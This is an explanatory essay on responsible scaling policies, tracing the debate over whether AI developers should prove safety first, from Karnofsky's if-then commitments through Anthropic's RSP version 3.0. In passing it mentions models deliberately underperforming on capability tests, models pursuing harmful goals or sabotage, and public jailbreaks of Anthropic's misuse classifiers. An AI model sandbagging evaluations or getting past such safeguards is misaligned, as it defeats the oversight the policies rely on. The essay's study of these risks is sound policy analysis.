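# The objection that responsible scaling policies reverse the burden of proof

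## How if-then commitments work and why their authors proposed them

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a set of published rules that tie the safeguards an AI company must have to the capabilities of its models. The company promises to add protections if tests suggest that a model is close to a stated dangerous ability, and to hold back training or release until those protections are ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. These policies are generally called safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats if-then promises as a key part of them.

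Critics object that the policies let development continue until someone shows it is dangerous, and argue that developers should first have to show it is safe. Their objection concerns the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and therefore who loses when the evidence is unclear. Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued over the same question, under the name of the precautionary principle, since long before anyone applied it to AI.

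### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle grew out of cases like asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because they lacked scientific proof, and by the time asbestos was shown to cause lung disease, it was too late for many of the people exposed. The weak form of the principle addresses that failure. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. Principle 15 does not specify who has to prove what.

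The strong form of the precautionary principle fills that gap. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on at a January 1998 meeting, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. Ordinarily, as IISD's *The Precautionary Principle* explains, whoever claims that an activity is harmful must back up the claim.

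According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the strong form of the precautionary principle requires proponents to show safety to a certain threshold, where previously opponents had to show harm to a certain threshold. Much therefore depends on where the threshold is set. People often think the strong form demands certainty, which would stop nearly everything. It is also the less accepted of the two forms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no agreed definition of the principle and reported that most experts do not think it requires a reversed burden of proof.

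Two arguments for reversing the burden of proof carry over to AI fairly well. The first is that the party creating a danger often holds most of the knowledge about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case and extends it to AI developers, arguing that they should understand their products before they sell them. The second is that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to look for evidence, while a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to know about the risks.

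RSPs satisfy the weak form fairly easily, because a company that adopts one prepares protections against harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. The dispute is mostly about the strong form, and about whether AI needs a proof-first rule, which would allow development to proceed only after the developer has shown that it is safe enough.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky set out the mechanism most fully in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called it an "if-then commitment", a term he credited to another paper. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not, the developer will delay release or further development. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and in 2023 had worked on the idea of RSPs with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC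 Evals.

His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that gave expert advice to anyone who asked would remove the first limit.

The commitment begins with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He placed it where a malicious person with a college education, but no deep knowledge of the field, would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help (he suggested more than 10 percent). For models below the threshold, the developer has to do little beyond testing.

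The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group produced a weapon. Karnofsky described substitutes, each cheaper and less direct than the last. Researchers can set novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using harmless materials, though this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert help novices in place of the model, see where the novices get stuck, and write questions about those points that can be put to the model quickly. Most testing in 2024 was simpler still and checked whether a model could answer questions about biology and chemistry or help a person answer them.

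A model that does badly on such tests is probably far from the threshold, because answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through the whole job. But a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore concluded that easy tests are reassuring only while models are weak. He wanted developers to specify "limit evals" as well, meaning the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so. One example is testing whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as the dangerous one. If a model passes even the limit evals, no practical test could show that it lacks the capability. Karnofsky thought the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption, so at that point, at least, doubt counts against the developer.

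Tests can also mislead. They may underestimate a model that would do much better with different prompts, some extra training or access to tools, so testers have to try hard to get its best performance. They may also overestimate a model that has memorised similar problems. To allow for underestimates, a developer can leave a safety buffer and act when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold. Toxicologists similarly set a dose for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100.

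Then come the safeguards, of which the example needs two kinds.

The first is against misuse. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" them by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets around the training. Under Karnofsky's commitment, the company may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. A "red team" checks this by attacking the safeguards, and certifies them only if its attacks fail.

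The second is against theft. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can undo its refusal training. So the company must store the model where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The same reasoning is an argument against publishing the weights of a model past the threshold, but Karnofsky left that question open because open models also have large benefits.

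If the developer cannot provide both safeguards, it should not release such a model or even store it. A company that has finished training the model is already storing it, so the company has to stop before training is complete. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this likely means pausing development at the first warning signs.

### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) had put most of this into a company policy a year before the primer appeared. ARC Evals advised on the policy, which was in the spirit of a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano was developing there. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Its core was a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of increasingly strict safeguards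 that Anthropic modelled loosely on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | Security for the stored model | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no catastrophic risk; a chess program, for example | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Current good practice, such as usage rules and refusal training |
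| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; states able to do so only at significant expense | Expert red teams fail to extract seriously dangerous help; automated detection of misuse; controls on use inside the company |
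| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if further work, at less than 1 percent of its training cost, would bring out the dangerous ability. Anthropic did not count refusal training as a safeguard in this test, because someone who stole the model could remove it. If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, the policy also ruled out using them as the baseline for judging Claude.

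To maintain its safety buffer, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would have grown at most fourfold by the next, to about four-sixths of the danger point, so the test would trigger before the model became dangerous. The arithmetic is sound, but the buffer depends on someone being able to estimate where the danger point lies, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

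When a model triggered a test, training could continue if the next level's security was already running. Otherwise Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a better one, revise the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and had its security in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

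All this depended on Anthropic's promise to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary for the British government, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The 2023 text allowed one exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in consultation with governments. Anthropic abandoned the pause commitment in February 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records.

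The burden of proof in the first RSP varied by level. Below ASL-3, work went ahead unless a test raised a warning. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to show before releasing anything that experts could not break its safeguards. For higher levels, it expected that it might need affirmative evidence that a model was safe, and conceded that producing such evidence was "generally not possible today".

### The case its authors made

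The first argument for if-then commitments was political. People disagree enormously about whether and when AI will become catastrophically dangerous, but they can still agree on what should happen if a model acquires a particular ability. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky pointed out that someone who expects the danger soon will expect the commitment to force serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Both can therefore agree to it, whereas an unconditional pause would require the second person to give up a great deal for a risk they don't believe in.

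In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that people campaigning for a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into a responsible scaling policy (RSP). He thought the strictest terms would be easier to win early, because they would apply only to future models, and companies and governments give up future gains more willingly than present ones. Hubinger disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP.

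Hubinger's version also went further towards a proof-first rule than the title might suggest. He thought researchers could already make reliable tests of what a model could do if it tried, but nobody knew how to build tests of what the most powerful models would try to do. For models that might be able to take control from humans, he wanted every RSP to leave an explicit blank where the safety test should go. Development would stop there until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to fill it. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

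The second, more practical reason was that a threshold gives a company something to plan towards. If it expects models to have the dangerous ability in a certain number of years, its security and misuse teams have that long to prepare. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic as saying that several of its safety and security teams already needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Anthropic also argued that when missing safeguards block the next model, a company has a commercial incentive to build them. It hoped that rivals with similar policies would start to compete on safety in a "race to the top".

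The last reason was that voluntary commitments could lead to regulation. Karnofsky sketched a sequence in which companies adopt commitments voluntarily and learn which tests and safeguards are workable, industry standards and outside audits follow, and regulators then turn the proven parts into law, conceivably within about two years. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with a field in which 80 percent of the players have accepted a standard and the rest are pressing on without it, though he gave no historical example. Christiano was more cautious. He said that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, but that published policies would give outsiders something definite to judge and criticise. He would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder. This argument is a political forecast, and Christiano noted that he was not an expert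 in politics and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew policy better.

None of the three claimed that RSPs would make AI development safe. Christiano guessed that a very good RSP, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and he thought it fair to complain that a private company creating a 1 percent risk of human extinction is not being "responsible". Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, governments would immediately enforce a global halt to work on more capable general AI, including much of the hardware for it. The halt would lift only when it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe. He promoted RSPs because the decision was not his and he saw no coalition for such a pause. He also worried about partial measures, such as a ban in only some countries, or a ban on large training runs that let better algorithms and more chips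 accumulate until it ended. Even so, he thought that a US moratorium on training beyond the current state of the art, lasting until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks, would probably be good.

In the 2024 primer he also wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He acknowledged that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause to keep careful companies from losing to careless ones. The clause would let a company set its promises aside if a developer without such promises was close to building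 more capable models.

When Karnofsky set out his views in 2023, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its RSP (Fortune, 2025), and his Harvard profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, lists the design of that policy as a focus of his job. His financial interest favored an RSP over an immediate pause, since an RSP allowed Anthropic to go on building. But he said he preferred the pause, and regulation stricter than companies would choose, which went against that interest.

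## The critics' case and the replies to it

Critics of RSPs make two separate complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that the policies reverse the burden of proof by letting companies build by default. The second is that the policies never state how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can check whether the safeguards are enough. A company could resolve the second complaint by publishing an exact risk tolerance and still build by default. A regulator could resolve the first by requiring proof of safety, but still not define "safe".

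### Whether building should be the default

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2023, mostly on the forum LessWrong, that RSPs set the wrong default. He worried that regulators who took RSPs as their model would let a company keep scaling (training ever more capable models) until auditors found clear signs of danger and proved its safeguards inadequate. In other high-risk industries, the company has to show safety first, as a drug company does when it brings evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. Wasil wanted AI developers to do the same, with a government body reviewing their evidence. In a paper with Andrea Miotti, he asked that companies show safety before they run critical experiments.

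He admitted that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would be enough. His own example was being able to explain fully, or almost fully, how a model reaches its decisions. He wanted regulators to err on the side of caution until companies could meet a standard of that kind.

Wasil also doubted that Anthropic's first RSP would stop anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had pointed out that the policy's conditions for scaling past the ASL-3 tests were largely a list of security measures, which Anthropic was confident it could carry out whatever its models were like. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the order still mattered, because the company had promised to pause if a model arrived before the security measures were in place. Wasil partly conceded when a prediction market gave a 35 percent chance of a pause lasting at least a month.

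The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that things would look much less dire if developers reversed the default, promising not to scale unless they really needed to and listing the signs that would show they did. He called scaling by default, with vague conditions for stopping, "a clear recipe for disaster". He gave every company's policy an F, though he ranked Anthropic's highest and welcomed stopping conditions as a first step.

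Soares was also lukewarm about requiring companies to demonstrate that they understood their models before scaling further. He doubted that regulators could judge such demonstrations, and he would drop the idea if it got in the way of a full halt.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so the pause would now stop nearly all work on leading models. The group is less clear about when work could resume. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* in one place requires a good enough consensus that developers know how to build AI that does what people intend, and in another requires the ability to build "provably safe AI". The second condition is much stricter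 and may be impossible to meet.

### What the defenders answered

One defender told Wasil that RSPs already put the burden on the company, because the company has to check whether its model could be dangerous. In 2023 the resulting safety argument was that Anthropic's tests had placed its model below ASL-3, so the model was probably safe. The defender thought this kept the overall risk under 1 percent for the time being, but conceded that the argument would fail at some point. A model might learn to do badly on tests on purpose, or its abilities might jump between rounds of testing.

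This reply is right about who does the work, but not about who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2023 policy, training could continue if a test found nothing, even if the test was weak. The defender more or less acknowledged this by suggesting that the argument should move on to how good the tests were.

A commenter who agreed with Wasil that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to scale worried that evidence of safety might itself require the scaling that the rule forbids. Much alignment research, on this view, needs more capable models to study. PauseAI answers that regulators could approve particular training runs whose safety they can assure. That helps if each run is a small step beyond models people already understand, but for a larger step, the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

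Others said that Wasil was in effect asking for a ban, since nobody knew what proof of safety would look like. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one speaker thought it quite unlikely that developers could make a good positive case for safety from a model's inner workings within five years, and that requiring one would therefore be close to a ban. Holden Karnofsky's concession that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability supports the same objection. This is not a problem for Soares, who wants a halt. But Wasil denied that his rule was a ban and set the standard at evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", so he needs a threshold short of certainty that some developer could meet.

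One commenter who shared Wasil's conclusion objected to using the FDA as a model, saying the agency had at times kept safe and effective medicines from patients. The commenter preferred aviation regulators.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) responded to the fear that governments would simply write RSPs into law. He argued that people can agree that certain findings would justify a pause without agreeing that nothing else would. In his view, legislators will treat the industry's own standard as a minimum if there is political support for strict rules, and if there is none, getting companies to accept any conditional pause is a large gain. Wasil accepted part of this, because governments find it easier to require what companies already do, but he still wanted RSP advocates to say publicly that developers should have to produce positive evidence of safety.

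Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the essay, questioned the premise that a pause lacked support, citing surveys that suggested the public would back a strongly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people might support a pause on scaling but not the version Karnofsky preferred, which also covered chips. Keeping that up for more than ten years, he said, would probably mean dismantling companies like Nvidia.

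In the same essay, Karnofsky conceded that it was already hard to rule out that a modest scale-up from the models of late 2023 would produce one that posed catastrophic risks. This concession helps the critics more than any of the replies hurts them, because under a rule requiring proof of safety first, that uncertainty alone would have been a reason to stop.

### A clean test result in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much the two rules differ. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having some dangerous ability. The test for that ability catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would also clear 810 of the 900 harmless ones. So about 2.4 percent of the cleared models (20 of 830) would be dangerous.

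Because the test found nothing, an if-then rule lets the company go ahead, but a proof-first rule that allows a 0.1 percent chance of the ability does not. This test misses 20 percent of dangerous models, and the company would need one that misses fewer than about 0.8 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test meets that standard, testers would have to try it on roughly 370 models known to be dangerous and catch every one.

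Combining tests is easier. If their errors were independent, four tests with the original error rates would bring the chance below 0.1 percent, although about a third of the harmless models would be wrongly flagged by at least one test. But the errors may well not be independent, because a model that hides an ability from one test could hide it from all four.

Critics can say that the if-then rule accepted a 2.4 percent chance that nobody had chosen or written down. Defenders can say that the test removed about three quarters of the original risk, while the stricter rule requires a test that nobody could validate. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, the speaker more favourable to RSPs thought that tests could show when the risk of catastrophe rose above 1 percent, but that a 0.1 percent threshold might be harder to test for. The other speaker doubted that such tests would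 stay reliable once companies were trying to get past them.

The example's starting figure of 10 percent does not come from the test. Someone who started at 0.4 percent would end up under 0.1 percent after the same clean result, so people who disagreed about the danger beforehand can reasonably still disagree afterward.

The 2.4 percent figure is also the chance that a model has the ability, not the chance of a disaster. If one in a hundred models with the ability led to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.024 percent, and a proof-first rule that tolerated a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would let the company proceed. The result therefore depends heavily on what the tolerance measures, and Anthropic's first RSP did not set a tolerance.

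### Thresholds without a risk tolerance

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Siméon Campos, 2023) centres on that omission. Campos leads SaferAI, a non-profit that later scored companies' safety frameworks, and at the time he was also working on AI standards in European and international bodies. He describes risk management as demonstrating that risks are below an acceptable level. By that standard, an organisation that answers "we don't know" has failed, and the less it understands its system, the harder it is to claim safety.

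Campos argued that capability thresholds describe symptoms of risk without stating the risk itself. ARC Evals had proposed a threshold at which a model could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. He argued that nobody can say why the threshold should be most of them, or whether 10 percent would be acceptable, without first setting a risk tolerance, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. He also objected to Anthropic's RSP calling it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own outside the company, because the word could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

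He compared the parts of an RSP with ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management from the International Organization for Standardization.

| Part of an RSP | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: the amount and type of risk the organisation will take | Likelihoods, and an argument that models which pass the tests are safe |
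| Protections and evaluations | Analysis of causes, likelihoods and consequences, checked against the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those from abilities in combination |
| Response: pausing if protections fall behind | Treatment of each risk | A level of risk that the safeguards have to reach |
| Accountability | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before the company has taken most of the risk |

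ISO 31000 is an undemanding standard, and Campos noted that risk experts in other industries consider such documents extremely weak. It also lets an organisation set its own risk tolerance, and one of the options it lists is to take more risk "in order to pursue an opportunity". A company could follow it and still accept an enormous risk. But the company would have to state how much risk it accepts, so this part of the critique is more about disclosure than about the burden of proof.

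Campos's example of stricter practice was the nuclear industry. The US regulator requires reactor designs to have an expected frequency of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. US utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, the best operating plants achieve about once in a million, and the next generation should come close to once in 10 million. Engineers can make these estimates because they know how a reactor works and how it fails, and AI developers lack that knowledge about their systems. But Campos pointed out that nuclear engineers began estimating in the 1970s, when they too had few accidents to learn from, and that estimating made the industry more careful.

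He put three failures of RSPs above the rest. The first was the missing numbers. The second was the lack of any process for finding risks that nobody had thought of, and he cited Chernobyl, where engineers had not believed the accident was possible. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported several answers above 1 percent, the highest being 5 percent. The poll was informal, and opinion elsewhere differed. The speaker in the dialogue who favoured RSPs was not very worried about ASL-3 models. The third failure was the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause".

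His proposals were fairly modest. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", state at the top that they could not show the measures to be sufficient, and point to the regulation they thought would be sufficient. He also wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. The panel would estimate the probability that a given state would steal an ASL-3 model within a year, the consequences of the theft, and the probability of a catastrophe before the ASL-4 tests gave a warning. It would publish its method but could keep the most sensitive answers private.

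Hubinger replied under Campos's post. He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient, and said the real disagreement was over whether putting RSPs into law would make better laws easier to pass later. He thought it would, because legislators would keep getting new occasions to act as AI's economic impact grew. Campos thought there would be too little time for that. He asked for one example of an industry that had substantially tightened its safety rules within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes.

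Karnofsky's answer, in *We're Not Ready*, was that good AI regulation would be very hard to design, so it was better for someone to make a first attempt and learn from its shortcomings than to wait for a finished system. In December 2024 he again argued for releasing frameworks early and improving them. This is a decent reason to publish a policy with gaps, but a weaker reason to leave out a risk tolerance, since a company could publish a rough figure and revise that too.

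### The escape clause

ARC Evals offered an optional version of the clause that let a company race ahead of less careful rivals if it justified the decision to its board, its employees and the state. Campos described this as "effectively killing commitments", because every company believes it is the responsible one. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to argue that they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta to argue that it had to be there to keep power from concentrating. He also doubted that having to answer to the state would help much, since a state that needed a company to rescue it would hardly be paying close attention. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause.

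Campos accepted that careful companies could lose to careless ones, the problem Karnofsky wanted such a clause to solve. He also suggested that each company promise to adopt sufficient safety measures if all the other large developers did so too, with reliable enforcement and government approval. If rivals refuse to cooperate, the company keeps building under either his proposal or the escape clause, but his proposal makes clear to the public from the start that the strict measures are not in force.

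The dispute continued after the first RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, even if readers had thought the policy was more binding. The emergency exception in the 2023 text was narrower than the warning the employee described. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

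## What Anthropic did as its models neared the thresholds

Before any of its models reached a serious threshold, Anthropic changed how the thresholds worked. Under the 2023 policy, stricter safeguards applied only after a test fixed in advance raised a warning. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced those tests with a duty to make "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This put the burden of proof at this step on Anthropic, which also judged whether it had met it.

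Other parts of the policy became looser. The same revision dropped the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below, so ASL-4 remained largely undefined.

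### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the models it thought might need them, though it had not established that any of those models could seriously help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some models had clearly approached a threshold while it remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it, and that it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at Anthropic, wrote that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

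The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal.

Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. Oliver Habryka doubted that the safeguards would hinder a serious attacker and cited a public jailbreak that had taken about ten hours. That jailbreak concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. But the same people later got past the biology filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed.

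The security half of ASL-3 was less successful. The same month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger came from many outsiders using a jailbreak. Karnofsky later acknowledged that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from taking the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's argument may be right, but its policy did not bind it very tightly if it could redefine a requirement in the month it had to meet it.

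### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic called its position on biological weapons a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

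A similar problem arose with automated AI research. The policy then in force had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

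Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards, in line with the precautionary principle. The policy required a pause only if the safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic judged that the ASL-3 safeguards were, so it did not pause. Defenders of RSPs can point out that a company spent heavily to guard against a danger nobody had demonstrated. But the episode did not test the commitment to pause, though the next thresholds would, because their safeguards were much harder to build.

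The ambiguity was more damaging to the political case for RSPs. Anthropic had hoped to use its findings to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it now said its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking them. Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to expect a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for everyone to see the danger.

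A proof-first rule does not need such a line, since unclear evidence would be enough to hold a model back. If the rule applied to every developer, newer models would have to wait for the results of the laboratory trials and could not overtake them. But the trial Anthropic supported was inconclusive, so the wait could have been very long.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, without the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

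- The zone of ambiguity weakened the public case that AI was dangerous.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and talk of safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

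Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

The new text relies on the collective action argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise because it expected a conflict, before the promise had led it to pause.

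Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table lists both alongside the ratings from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first of its new risk assessments.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry | Anthropic's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
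| Helping moderately resourced teams, such as those with expert backing, make new types of weapon | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise governments | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
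| Automating the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, regular checks on models' behaviour | A strong argument covering the most capable states, malicious employees and the models' own goals | Very low |

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are close to a proof-first rule. Developers would have to argue that their systems are safe, and Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide whether the arguments are good enough. Karnofsky said the approach was inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which Akash Wasil had proposed as a model in 2023. Anthropic now recommends that all developers follow roughly the rule Wasil wanted, but it will not commit to following it alone.

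Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

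Siméon Campos warned in 2023 that an escape clause would nullify the commitments around it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how the clause grew. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under both versions, Anthropic started from a high standard and could relax it. Since version 3.0, it has started from a lower standard, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

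Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise of more disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover some models that only its own staff use and explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

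The chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met. The reviewer comments publicly but cannot stop a release. The ratings in the February summary are also given in words, so Campos's objection to "unlikely" applies to "very low" as well.

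### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy and defended it in his own name. One of his arguments was that, under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years, because he saw no other way to protect a model against states in time. He thought this put great pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked the ability or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure so that staff could describe the risks honestly.

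He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. With the evidence so unclear, others would see it as a false alarm and rivals would see an opportunity. He accepted that stopping alone might someday be right, but did not think anyone could specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise it. In his experience, ambitious but achievable goals had worked better. The ASL-3 work had been urgent, whereas the ASL-4 goals were so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope they would be enough.

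The incentive problem is real, but removing the penalty for an honest answer is only one solution. Another is to let someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Wasil wanted. Karnofsky's 2023 preference for a global halt went against his financial interest, while his 2026 argument agrees with it. His support for the 2026 argument is therefore weaker evidence than his earlier concession was, though the argument may still be right.

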